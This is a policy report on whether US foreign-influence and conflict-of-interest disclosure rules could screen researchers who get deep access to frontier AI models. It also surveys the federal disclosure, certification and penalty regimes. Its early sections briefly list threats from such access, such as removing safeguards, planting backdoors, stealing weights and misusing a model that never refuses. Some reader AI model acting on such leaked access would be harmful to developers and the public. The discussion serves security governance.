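# Foreign-Influence and Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure Rules as a Screen for Researchers Seeking Access to AI Models

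## What disclosure rules are for, and why they matter for access to AI models

Research disclosure rules require scientists to tell a funder or employer about outside jobs, income, contracts and other support. Universities have long used such rules to catch financial bias. In January 2021 the United States government gave them a second purpose, research security, which means protecting research from theft, covert direction or misuse by foreign governments. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33) directed every agency that funds research to require these disclosures. A year later the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) set out how agencies should do so. Later in 2022 Congress barred members of certain "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards.

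Companies that build the most advanced AI models let some outside researchers examine unreleased models, because outsiders find dangers that a company's own staff may miss. Those researchers see things that rivals and foreign states would like to have. As of May 2026, no shared international standard governed this kind of access, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Two months later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). A form that asks about foreign ties is an obvious candidate for screening these researchers, because it costs little and most American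 academics have already filled one in.

### What deep access exposes

Deep model access means access beyond the public product. It may involve using an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards removed, viewing the model's internal activity, retraining it, or holding its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its developer.

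*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, divides those seeking access to AI models into governments that want to assess a model before anyone else, independent evaluators who test its safety and security, and cybersecurity researchers who use models for defense. A disclosure form would mostly screen the evaluators and the academics who do similar work. Each developer currently decides how much access to give them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, they usually get a query interface that rarely opens more than a few weeks before launch. Developers have allowed deeper access in some cases, including tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and pilots with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research.

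*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels of depth. The table follows this scheme, and its entry on black-box leaks also draws on Hurel and colleagues.

| Depth | What the researcher can do | What it adds to safety testing | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read outputs, sometimes with the model's refusals or filters switched off | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Working ways past safeguards, hazardous answers, the abilities of an unreleased model |
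| Grey-box | Also see the model's probabilities for each next word and some internal activity, and fine-tune (retrain) it on chosen data | Gives a better estimate of the worst the model can do | Details of the model's design, recipes for removing safeguards, weak points in its filters |
| White-box | Read and change all internal activity, and fine-tune with a custom objective | Can uncover behavior that querying misses entirely | Enough information to reconstruct internal parameters, perhaps even weights |

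A tester who can only query a model can try just a small fraction of the possible inputs, and so may miss dangerous behavior by asking the wrong questions. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative and argue that deeper access makes it less likely. Testers may also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, yet Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month-long background check would have taken more than four times as long as that test.

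Stolen weights would be the gravest loss, but a company can grant deep access without handing them over. Researchers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's premises. Other secrets are harder to contain. A researcher who learns how a company prepared its training data and shaped the model's behavior may know enough to help a rival build something similar. Evaluators who work for several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. Test results reveal what an unreleased model can do and where it is weak, and transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens. A malicious tester with a version of the model that never refuses could do harm without leaking anything, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack.

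Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers by type of access. They judge the ability to alter a model's internals the riskiest, since an intruder could plant a backdoor or strip out safety controls. They rate read-only access to the internals as high-risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and even plain querying as high-risk for one danger, finding ways around safeguards. The ratings are based on the opinions of 39 specialists, gathered in workshops and consultations that Google supported. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

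In February 2023 Meta gave researchers LLaMA, a language model then under development, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and point to weak protections, because Meta had approved the recipients but had not restricted access to the underlying files.

### Insider risk, and what a form may look for

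Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access leaks, steals or sabotages what they can reach. An outside researcher becomes an insider in this sense once they have access to a model. The National Science and Technology Council's definition of the threat includes complacent and unintentional acts, so it covers a careless tester who stores transcripts on an unprotected laptop as well as a spy.

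A disclosure form is only a partial screen. It can be used to check for a conflict of interest, a conflict of commitment, or signs of covert foreign direction, which people often confuse.

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's work or decisions. The White House memorandum limits its definition to financial ties, including those of a spouse or dependent child, that could directly and significantly affect how someone designs, conducts, reports or funds research. An evaluator who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing has a conflict of interest, even if no foreign party is involved. The shares could slant her results, and her employer can manage that risk by having her sell them or by giving the work to someone else.

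A conflict of commitment arises when outside duties compete with the time or loyalty that a researcher owes an employer or funder. The usual case is a professor with a full-time post at one university who promises several months a year to another. The White House memorandum also counts obligations to share information improperly or to withhold it from an employer. These obligations matter more to AI developers than competing demands on a researcher's time. For example, a visiting researcher may have no money at stake and plenty of free time, but hold a scholarship that requires him to report regularly on the host laboratory's work.

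Covert foreign direction, in which someone abroad steers a researcher and both hide it, is conduct rather than a circumstance. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), by JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, divides foreign influence into reward, deception, coercion and theft. These reinforce one another. JASON gives the example of a recruitment contract that forbids the researcher to mention it. Once he has hidden the contract from his university, the foreign sponsor can threaten to expose him. This is perhaps the best security argument for disclosure, because a sponsor cannot threaten to reveal what the employer already knows.

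But disclosure forms cover jobs, money and contracts rather than espionage itself, so the reader has to infer whether a tie might carry instructions. A researcher who spies out of loyalty, or because relatives at home are under pressure, may have no contract to declare. JASON also cautions against reading too much into ties. It found that some of what investigators took for theft was ordinary academic generosity, such as a professor helping a former postdoctoral researcher set up a laboratory abroad, and it urged institutions to judge émigré scientists on their own actions, not those of the governments they left.

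### Foreign talent programs

Of researchers' foreign ties, Washington worried most about membership in foreign talent recruitment programs, in which a foreign state or a linked body offers researchers benefits such as pay, posts, honors, research funds, laboratory space, housing or travel. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. Many programs aim to bring scientists to the sponsoring country, while others let them keep their American jobs and federal grants and work abroad part of the year.

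Membership in a foreign talent program is not in itself illegal, and JASON saw nothing intrinsically wrong with recruiting scientists this way. American universities also attract foreign scientists with named chairs, start-up money and help with housing. The government was concerned about the terms of some programs. The White House memorandum describes programs that seek unpublished data, proprietary software and intellectual property, sometimes by illicit means, for a foreign state's military or economic goals. Some also instruct members to hide their participation from American institutions. A scientist under such a contract could use a federally funded laboratory in one country and deliver the results in another without the funder or the university knowing.

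By the end of 2019, few in government disputed that there was a problem, but JASON described its scale and scope as "poorly defined," even though it had seen classified as well as public evidence. It cited a study of co-authored papers that had identified 188 scholars in the United States with ties to foreign military institutions. It also noted that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, was finding more undeclared conflicts, partly because the agency was looking harder. Neither finding measures how much technology left the country.

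People also disagreed about the remedy. A November 2019 Senate staff report on China's talent plans suggested new, limited restrictions on federally funded basic research. The Federation of American Scientists, comparing the two, noted that JASON rejected this approach as impractical and likely to backfire. Since 1985 federal policy had held that basic research should stay as unrestricted as possible, and JASON wanted to keep that policy. It proposed instead to broaden the idea of research integrity to include full disclosure of scientists' commitments, with universities and funders treating a failure to disclose much as they treat other scientific misconduct.

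Disclosure entered American research security partly as an alternative to restricting access to research. It was a rule for laboratories that meant to publish nearly everything, where the worry was that researchers secretly answered to someone else or gave outsiders early access to results. The developer of an unreleased AI model, by contrast, may never intend to publish the weights, and would lose control of them if a single copy leaked.

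### Disclosure and clearance

Security clearances are an older way to protect secrets than disclosure rules. A clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. The process also relies partly on self-reporting, since the applicant starts by filling in a long questionnaire. Investigators then check the answers against records and interviews, and officials weigh all the evidence, including matters unrelated to research, such as debt or criminal history. The applicant has no access until they decide.

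Under a disclosure rule, researchers report their outside support and relationships, and their employer certifies to the funding agency that they know of this duty. The agency can ask for the contracts behind a declared tie, but it does not ordinarily send investigators. The National Science and Technology Council says the aim is to make it harder for people to conceal support and relationships that would have mattered to a funding decision.

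Penalties are mainly for failing to disclose. The White House memorandum allows an agency to end a grant, keep the grant but remove the person, or bar someone from federal funding, and it notes that deliberate false statements may bring civil or criminal penalties. Holding a foreign post generally breaks the rule only if the researcher hides it. This is why critics said the Justice Department's China Initiative, which was set up to prosecute Chinese espionage, was pursuing people for badly completed forms, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recounts. The main exception is the 2022 ban on members of malign talent programs, because membership itself disqualifies a researcher.

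Some federal laboratories use a stricter method that stops short of full clearance. Paul Doucette of Battelle, a nonprofit that helps run the Energy Department's laboratories, described it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). He said the department screens everyone who enters its sites or networks and rejects about 10 percent of foreign nationals' requests. The department has protected research since the Manhattan Project, and Doucette called such measures unprecedented for civilian science agencies. As a member of the intelligence community, the department also sees threat assessments that a university does not. A company reviewing disclosure forms on its own would have only the applicant's word and whatever public information it could find.

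### The trade-off for AI developers

Lists of recommended protections already include screening people. Hurel and colleagues include "security screening of personnel" among their controls against model theft, along with secure computing environments, session logs and limits on what leaves the building. They do not specify what the screeners should ask, and a disclosure rule is one possible answer. Unlike a log, which records what a researcher did with the model, a disclosure form might reveal beforehand that the researcher has promised to report to someone else.

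But screening can harm the people it screens. Eric Lander, the White House science adviser who introduced the 2022 guidance, warned that if policy drove away foreign talent or fed xenophobia against Asian Americans, the country would do "more damage to ourselves than any competitor or adversary could." He also conceded that the guidance had not settled how the government would use the information in funding decisions, and that vague pressure on researchers could create a chilling atmosphere. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation. A scientist may turn down a legitimate collaboration in Beijing, or never apply for access to a model, because she cannot tell how an official will interpret an honest answer.

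Charnock and colleagues value outside evaluators of AI models partly because their varied expertise and methods can expose a developer's blind spots. A disclosure rule that reduced the number of applicants could therefore leave dangerous abilities undetected in models that are then released to the public. Whether the rule would be worth having depends on how many leaks begin with a foreign tie that the researcher could have declared, and on how many capable and honest testers it would keep out.

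## What federal rules require researchers to disclose

American rules treat a researcher's foreign ties in three ways. She must declare most ties under NSPM-33 and a statute enacted in the same month. The ban on malign talent programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 makes some ties disqualifying. Since October 2025 the Pentagon has also refused to fund research with foreign institutions on a government list, and in July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a similar ban.

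### Who must disclose, and what

The White House memorandum covers people with significant influence over federally funded research. Principal investigators (the scientists who lead a project), other key members of the team, researchers in federal laboratories and the officials who run grant programs must make a full declaration. It has four parts:

- employment and organizational affiliations;
- positions and appointments at home or abroad, including unpaid, part-time and honorary ones;
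- programs that a foreign government or institution sponsors, including any the researcher has only applied to join;
- "other support," meaning every resource that helps with the researcher's professional work, whatever its source.

Peer reviewers and advisory panel members do not have to disclose other support. They see unpublished ideas but do not carry out the project, so requiring less disclosure from them makes some sense. An AI developer could likewise require less disclosure from a tester who only queries a model than from one who retrains it.

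Besides grants, other support includes laboratory space at another university, borrowed equipment, a gift with conditions attached, and a visiting student whose scholarship someone else pays. Researchers must disclose American support as well as foreign support, so an official looking for signs of foreign direction has to pick them out from domestic grants and courtesy titles. The four parts do not cover citizenship, relatives abroad or political views. Congress later required agencies by law to carry out the research security rules in the CHIPS and Science Act without targeting or stigmatizing people for their race, ethnicity or national origin.

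The memorandum instructs agencies, while researchers' own legal duty to disclose comes from section 223 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which is also in the U.S. Code. Section 223 applies to grants from agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research. It requires each covered individual on an application to disclose the amount, type and source of all current and expected research support. A covered individual is someone who contributes to the project in a substantive, meaningful way and whom the agency designates as covered.

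In practice, the duty to disclose falls on senior and key personnel. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Current and Pending Support Form* notes that this group typically excludes graduate students. A doctoral student who runs the experiments every day may therefore file nothing, even though her supervising professor must disclose.

### The forms and the signature

Researchers make their disclosures on two common forms, which a group of agencies completed in late 2023. NSF maintains both, according to its *Pre- and Post-award Disclosures Relating to the Biographical Sketch*. A memo from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2024) allows an agency to depart from the forms for reasons such as a conflicting statute or regulation.

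The biographical sketch is a short résumé that helps the agency judge whether the team can do the work. *Common Biographical Sketch* also requires researchers to disclose contracts connected with programs sponsored by foreign governments or institutions. The current and pending support form covers money and other resources, including any the researcher expects but has not yet received.

*Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (Bell, 2026) describes how researchers certify their disclosures. Many agencies have researchers complete the forms through SciENcv, an online system that links to a personal identification number. University staff may help prepare a form, but only the researcher can certify it. She certifies that her disclosure is "current, accurate, and complete" and that she is not a party to a malign foreign talent program. She also acknowledges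 that false statements and omissions may lead to prosecution under several named statutes. Her university's own certification does not cover the accuracy of her answers.

Researchers also have a duty to update their disclosures, since circumstances change during a grant. The White House memorandum calls for updates every year, or more often where appropriate. A researcher who signs the *Common Form for Current and Pending (Other) Support* agrees to revise her disclosure whenever the agency asks, both before and during the award. A tie that begins shortly after a yearly update can still go unreported for months unless the agency asks. For a test of an AI model that lasts a few days, only the first declaration would matter.

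Agencies can also check what researchers disclose. Since December 2025, NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) has required universities to keep copies of key staff's foreign contracts and produce them on request. NSF also reserves the right to use analytical tools to look for undisclosed ties.

Universities that receive NSF money must also report each year any source that gave them $50,000 or more in gifts or contracts and is linked to a country of concern. Countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country that the Secretary of State adds. The NSF exempts ordinary tuition payments but counts money that arrives through an intermediary.

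### Security programs at large universities

The White House memorandum requires any research institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support to certify that it runs a research security program. The guidelines that OSTP issued in July 2024 give such a program four parts, which BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, a law firm's briefing, summarizes:

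- cybersecurity suited to federally funded research;
- foreign travel security, such as briefings before a trip, protection for laptops and data, and reporting of incidents;
- research security training, including how to recognize insider threats;
- export control training, along with checks against lists of restricted parties.

These measures address dangers that a personal declaration cannot, such as someone copying a researcher's laptop in a hotel room, since the researcher would have no foreign tie to report.

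The requirement has taken effect slowly. Each agency has to adopt its own policy, after which institutions have up to 18 months to comply, so BakerHostetler warned universities against relying on a single deadline of July 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a requirement and then rescinded it in September 2025, according to the *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025), a guide from COGR, an association of research universities. In February 2026, more than five years after the memorandum, universities were still waiting for agencies to put the certification into effect and for final standards on cybersecurity and travel, according to *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a status list from the Association of American Universities (AAU).

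### The ban on malign talent programs

The CHIPS and Science Act treats government staff more strictly than grant recipients. Under section 10631, people who work for a federal research agency may not join any foreign talent recruitment program. University researchers may join an ordinary program if they disclose it, but not a malign one.

Section 10632 enforces the ban through certification. Each covered individual must certify when applying, and every year during the award, that they are not a party to a malign program. Their institution must certify that it has made them aware of the rule and that they have complied with it. The rule does not apply to awards that researchers applied for before their agency adopted its policy. The NSF applies the ban to awards made after May 20, 2024, but requires the yearly certification only from principal investigators and co-principal investigators.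 The NSF says it intends to extend the yearly certification to all key personnel.

Some institutions go further than the law requires. Harvard University's *Policy on Participation in Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2024) applies the ban to all sponsored research, including work without federal funding. A private AI developer could likewise adopt the definition.

*Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024) defines an ordinary talent program as any program, position or activity in which a foreign government, or a body based in or linked to a foreign country, gives someone pay or another benefit. The definition does not require any effort to recruit. Many paid posts at foreign universities would meet it, and the guidelines rely on a list of exceptions to exclude the harmless ones.

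A program is malign only if it meets two further requirements. One concerns its terms. The researcher must receive the benefit in exchange for at least one of the following:

- transferring intellectual property, data or other non-public information abroad without authorization, if it belongs to an American entity or came out of a federal award;
- having to recruit trainees or other researchers into the program;
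- setting up a laboratory or company, or taking a job, with a foreign institution in breach of a federal award's terms;
- being unable to leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- accepting limits on his capacity to carry out a federal award, or work that substantially duplicates one;
- having to win grants from the sponsoring government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient;
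- having to omit credit to his home institution or federal funder where the rules require it;
- having to hide his participation from his employer or the federal agency;
- having a conflict of interest or conflict of commitment that breaks a federal award's terms.

Some items on this list reveal more than others. A duty of secrecy or an unauthorized transfer of data points directly to a security problem. A duty to win grants for the host reveals less, since an American university might well expect the same of its own professors. The three items on foreign jobs, duplicate work and conflicts make little sense for someone without a federal award. But the item on unauthorized transfers, as written, would cover an AI company's trade secrets, because it protects non-public information owned by any American entity.

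The other requirement is that the program be sponsored by a country of concern, a body based in one, or an academic institution on the Section 1286 list, or that the program itself appear on that list. The list, named for a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, is the Pentagon's record of foreign institutions and talent programs linked to problematic activity. Congress told the Pentagon to include academic institutions that engage in malicious practices or operate under the direction of a military or intelligence agency. The fiscal 2025 edition contains 130 organizations from China, Russia and Iran, according to Military Times. Since all three are countries of concern, programs sponsored by institutions based there would meet the requirement even if the institutions were not on the list.

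*HR 7686*, which passed the House in the previous Congress, would have simplified the definition by deleting the sponsorship requirement and counting only benefits from countries of concern. *42 USC 19237* still had both requirements in September 2025.

Congress also barred agencies from using the ban to stop researchers from presenting or publishing uncontrolled scientific information, taking part in conferences and projects that involve open and reciprocal exchange, or advising foreign students and writing recommendations at their request. Agency heads can protect other activities too. These protections do not apply if an institution or talent program on the Section 1286 list funds, organizes or manages the activity. The Act therefore protects a lecture at an unlisted Chinese university but does not guarantee protection for one at a listed university.

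### Three arrangements under the test

A professor who spends a sabbatical year at Oxford, with a stipend and an office from the university, must list the visiting post on her biographical sketch and report the resources Oxford gives her for her research. She must do so even though the OSTP guidelines, which use Oxford as an example, don't count such a sabbatical as a foreign talent program if it doesn't conflict with the funding agency's interests. The sabbatical would be allowed even without that exclusion, because Britain is not a country of concern and Oxford is not on the Section 1286 list. It might not be allowed if a Chinese state program paid for the year and required her to recruit colleagues, because the rules depend on who sponsors the arrangement and on what terms, regardless of where the work takes place.

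A computer scientist who works for a salary at a Chinese university every July, and declares the post, is a harder case. The salary is a benefit and the university meets the sponsorship requirement because it is in China, so whether the arrangement is malign depends on the contract. If he only has to teach, can resign with normal notice and has not promised the same weeks to a federal grant, the contract contains none of the nine terms, and he can truthfully certify that he is not in a malign program. Declaring the post lets the agency check for overlapping commitments, but a clause that obliged him to recruit students into the program would make the arrangement malign even if he had reported it fully.

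Although the CHIPS and Science Act permits his arrangement, he could still lose access to two of the government's main sources of research money under the newer rules on listed institutions. If the university is on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's funding bar covers research with him because he is its employee. The NSF's planned ban would exclude him for as long as he held the post.

In the last case, a biologist accepts laboratory funds from a Chinese provincial government under a contract that forbids her to tell her American employer. That clause alone makes the program malign. Because the contract requires silence, the program remains malign even if she tells her university and the agency everything, and she cannot truthfully sign the certification while she is in it. Leaving makes her eligible again because the ban applies only to current participation, though the OSTP guidelines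 let agencies impose safeguards based on past membership.

If an institute in Switzerland imposed the same secrecy clause, the program would ordinarily fall outside the definition because Switzerland is not a country of concern. The researcher would still have to break either the contract or the disclosure law. The definition therefore does not cover some arrangements that an AI developer would have good reason to refuse, such as a contract requiring a tester to report secretly to a company in a friendly country.

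### Penalties

An agency can reject an application if the support a researcher disclosed violates federal law or the agency's terms, even if she disclosed it honestly. Under section 223, it can take harsher measures only if she knowingly failed to disclose. It may then suspend or end the award, or stop funding her temporarily or permanently. It may also have her debarred, which excludes her from government funding more widely.

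The agency can also record the failure in a federal database to alert other agencies, and refer it to its inspector general or to law enforcement. The White House memorandum encourages agencies to share names early in serious cases, where the law allows, and to consider warning other funders before reaching a final decision. Section 223 requires an agency, as far as practicable, to tell the researcher the specific reason for its action and give her a way to contest it, and it requires debarment to follow set procedures and standards of evidence.

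Officials have discretion over how severely to respond to a violation. Bell lists the factors in the government's 2022 guidance, which include the harm done, the researcher's intent and knowledge of the rules, any pattern of violations, the timing of the disclosure, and the training available to her. If a conflict comes to light through a foreign contract, agencies can remove the researcher, reduce the award or end it.

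Universities can largely protect themselves from these measures by informing their staff of the rules. Under section 223, an agency may punish an institution only if the institution failed to make its researchers aware of the rules, knew of an omission and did not fix it before applying, or is owned, controlled or substantially influenced by the researcher at fault. Bell concludes that the new certifications have shifted liability from universities to individual researchers.

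The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal funds. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that "knowingly" includes recklessly. A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and each invoice on a grant can count as a separate claim. According to Bell, the government has used the Act mostly against health care fraud and research institutions, rather than against individual professors.

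Criminal charges require more proof. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers people who knowingly and willfully conceal or falsify a material fact, meaning one that could influence the government's decision. An honest misreading of the form should not meet that standard. Judges and juries rejected several of the Justice Department's cases against scientists. The certification also cites statutes on false claims and major fraud against the United States.

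These civil and criminal statutes protect the federal government's dealings and money. A researcher who lied on a private AI developer's form would ordinarily face only the consequences under her access agreement, such as losing access or being sued for breach of contract.

### What is in force in December 2026

The big research agencies have all adopted the common forms, and most require the malign-program certification, but the details differ. The table combines the AAU and COGR lists and the NSF's notice with two later updates. Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement* gives the NIH's current rule on forms, and University of New Mexico (2026) describes the Energy Department's new rule on conflicts.

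| Agency | Common forms | Malign-program certification | Security training | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | In use | Required, with yearly renewal by project leaders | Since December 2, 2025 | Universities must keep copies of foreign contracts |
| Pentagon | In use, though details vary by branch | Required | No department-wide rule as of February 2026 | A university that learns during a project of a researcher's malign-program membership must report it within five days |
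| Energy Department | For funding calls since January 1, 2026 | Required | Since May 1, 2025 | Since August 17, 2026, universities must review conflicts of interest before applying |
| NIH | Mandatory for all submissions since May 8, 2026 | Required | Since May 26, 2026 | Adds its own supplement to the biographical sketch |
| Agriculture Department | In use | Required | Since December 31, 2025 | Training covers everyone whom the recipient employs on the award |
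| NASA | In use | Not among the agencies requiring it in February 2026 | Since August 5, 2026 | Training covers co-investigators who spend at least 10 percent of their time on the award |

Congress made the largest recent change in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which barred Pentagon funding for universities' fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list. Fundamental research is work that scientists ordinarily publish openly. The bar took effect in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and covers joint projects, work with a listed institution's employees and use of its equipment. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act continued the prohibition, which also applies when a researcher receives support from a listed institution.

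The Pentagon's 2026 rules for fundamental research go beyond the Section 1286 list and prohibit collaboration with organizations on any of 13 government lists (Washburn 2026, *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*). These include the Commerce Department's Entity List of firms under export restrictions and the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies. According to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, publishing with a listed organization within the past five years may affect researchers' eligibility or lead the Pentagon to require safeguards. In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties to listed bodies by August 31 or risk losing future research funding.

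The NSF had until then decided case by case, but Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported its move to an outright ban. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the letter of July 8, 2026 that announced the policy, bars NSF funding for research with organizations on certain government lists or with their employees. There are 12 such lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Key researchers would also have to give up any appointment or research support from a listed organization while they held an NSF award, and they and their universities would certify compliance when they applied. The NSF scheduled the policy for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, but was already applying the restrictions in some reviews by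 early September.

The policy's reach depends partly on the meaning of "collaboration", which the NSF's letter did not define. Steptoe warned that the term might include joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. The lists also vary in purpose. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tells its researchers that the government created them under different laws and that they carry different legal restrictions. An organization may be listed for reasons unrelated to stealing research.

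Further restrictions are under discussion. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill Senator Banks introduced in May, would prohibit certain research relationships with foreign bodies across federal funding. The White House budget office has proposed a rule against collaboration with any country of concern, according to 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the journal *Science*. The article gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua University in Beijing recruited from Berkeley. Tsinghua is not on the NSF's lists, so an NSF-funded chemist could still work with Yaghi under the NSF's policy, but the proposed rule would forbid it.

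## How agencies judge a disclosure, and what a self-report can catch

After a researcher submits a disclosure form, an official has to decide what the answers mean. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NIH each have written procedures for this, according to *Research Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Their staff sort foreign ties by type and then judge whether a project needs mitigation, meaning conditions that reduce the risk. The Pentagon uses a risk matrix, a table that matches each kind of tie to a decision to fund, fund with conditions or refuse.

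### The Pentagon's risk matrix

Pentagon reviewers apply the matrix only to proposals already selected on technical merit, according to the law firm Crowell's briefing *New U.S. Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews for Universities* (2023). They look at everyone essential to the project. Besides the forms, they may use résumés, publications, university websites and social media, so a researcher who leaves a position off her form may reveal it elsewhere.

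The table compares two versions of the decision matrix. The original accompanied a June 2023 policy and appears in the Department of Defense's *DoD Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2024). The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published the current version on March 9, 2026, according to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

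| Type of tie | 2023 matrix | 2026 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | Prohibited: malign program after August 9, 2024. Mitigation required: program with any of the nine problematic terms after August 9, 2022. Weaker responses for earlier membership and for co-authors who are members | Prohibited: current membership in a malign program. Mitigation required: membership in the past five years, or a co-author who is a member |
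| Funding | Mitigation required: current money from a country of concern. Weaker responses for past money | Mitigation required: any such money in the past five years |
| Patents from US-funded research | Mitigation required: an undeclared patent filed first in a country of concern. Recommended: the same patent, declared. Suggested: an undeclared patent filed first in another foreign country | Mitigation required: a patent filed first in a country of concern, declared or not; an undeclared patent filed first elsewhere abroad; a joint patent with someone at a listed body |
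| Listed entities | Four lists. Mitigation required: a rewarded post since October 10, 2019, or an unrewarded one since August 9, 2022. Weaker responses for earlier posts and for co-authors at listed bodies | Thirteen lists. Prohibited: doing the funded research with a listed body or its employees. Mitigation required: any post in the past five years, or a co-author at a listed body |

The 2023 matrix had five outcomes: a ban, required mitigation, recommended mitigation, suggested mitigation and no action. If mitigation was required but impossible, the Pentagon had to reject the proposal. Much depended on dates. A paid post at a listed university in 2021 made mitigation compulsory, while one that ended in 2018 led only to a recommendation. The cutoffs followed public warnings, first a letter from the Pentagon's head of research to universities in October 2019 and then the CHIPS and Science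 Act, which became law in August 2022. Researchers who kept a tie after a warning faced harsher treatment than those who had dropped it earlier.

The 2026 matrix has three outcomes (prohibited, mitigation required and no mitigation needed) and a single five-year window. Older ties no longer count, which helps a scientist who left a Chinese post in 2019. But the Pentagon has abolished the milder responses, so even a small tie within the window requires mitigation. Reviewers also use the lists as they stand on the day of the review. A researcher who held an honorary title in 2023 at a university that the government listed in 2026 would need mitigation, although she could not have known the university would be listed. Under the 2023 rules, an unrewarded title counted as an "association" and often drew a weaker response than a rewarded post. The 2026 definition of affiliation drops that distinction.

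The 2026 matrix also requires mitigation for co-authorship, which the 2023 matrix only suggested. Under both versions, co-authorship alone cannot justify refusing a grant. The change followed an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described in its *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The committee counted about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025, more than 700 of them with bodies linked to China's defense research and industry. These figures measure contact and don't show that anything was lost, since anyone can read a published paper. Some of the papers probably came from grants that the Pentagon awarded before it had a matrix.

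Crowell lists mitigation measures of varying severity: training in insider risk, more frequent progress reports, handing over a foreign contract for review, resigning from a post, and leaving the project. Program staff choose among such measures case by case, so two researchers with the same tie may face different conditions. If the Pentagon decides that nothing would reduce the risk enough, it sends the university a letter explaining why and shares its findings with other parts of the department. The university can ask the under secretary for research to mediate, and that office can change the result if reviewers did not base their decision on the policy's factors.

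If a computer scientist works for a salary at a Chinese university every July and declares it, the salary alone makes mitigation compulsory, even if the university is on no list. Mitigation would remain compulsory for five years after he resigned. The Pentagon might only read his contract and ask for an extra progress report, or it might tell him to give up the post.

### The same tie under other rules

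NSF announced a different approach in 2024, a decision tree called TRUST. According to NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024), analysts look for current appointments and research support that raise concern, and for ties the researcher failed to disclose. A team of five or six people then considers whether the research itself could harm national security. Zhang (2024), in *Getting to 'Yes'*, a report from the American Institute of Physics, writes that analysts compare appointments with government lists. They would therefore not flag the computer scientist's summer job if his university were unlisted. He might still need a mitigation plan if he were building a quantum computer that could break standard encryption, which Rebecca Keiser, NSF's chief research security official, gave as an obvious case.

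NSF wanted to use its TRUST process to fund risky projects with safeguards rather than reject them. It might tell the team about the concern, have a researcher give up certain funding, or ask for more frequent reports. NSF tried the process on quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and planned to extend it to other technologies. But GAO found that TRUST did not specify risk factors, risk levels or a researcher's rights of appeal, and NSF officials acknowledged that they handled mitigation ad hoc. This leaves applicants unable to predict the result. NSF's planned ban on work with listed organizations would make decisions more predictable, but it would also rule out some projects that TRUST might have allowed with safeguards.

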